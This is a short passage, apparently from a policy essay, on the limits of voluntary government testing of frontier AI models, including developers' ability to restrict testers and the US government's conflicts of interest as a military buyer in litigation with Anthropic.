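No safety framework or survey answer would have revealed these flaws. But the agreements are voluntary, so a developer can limit what the testers see or withdraw. Governments also have conflicts of interest. The US government buys frontier models for its military and has fought Anthropic in court over the terms, which gives the company a reason to be careful about what it shows government testers.
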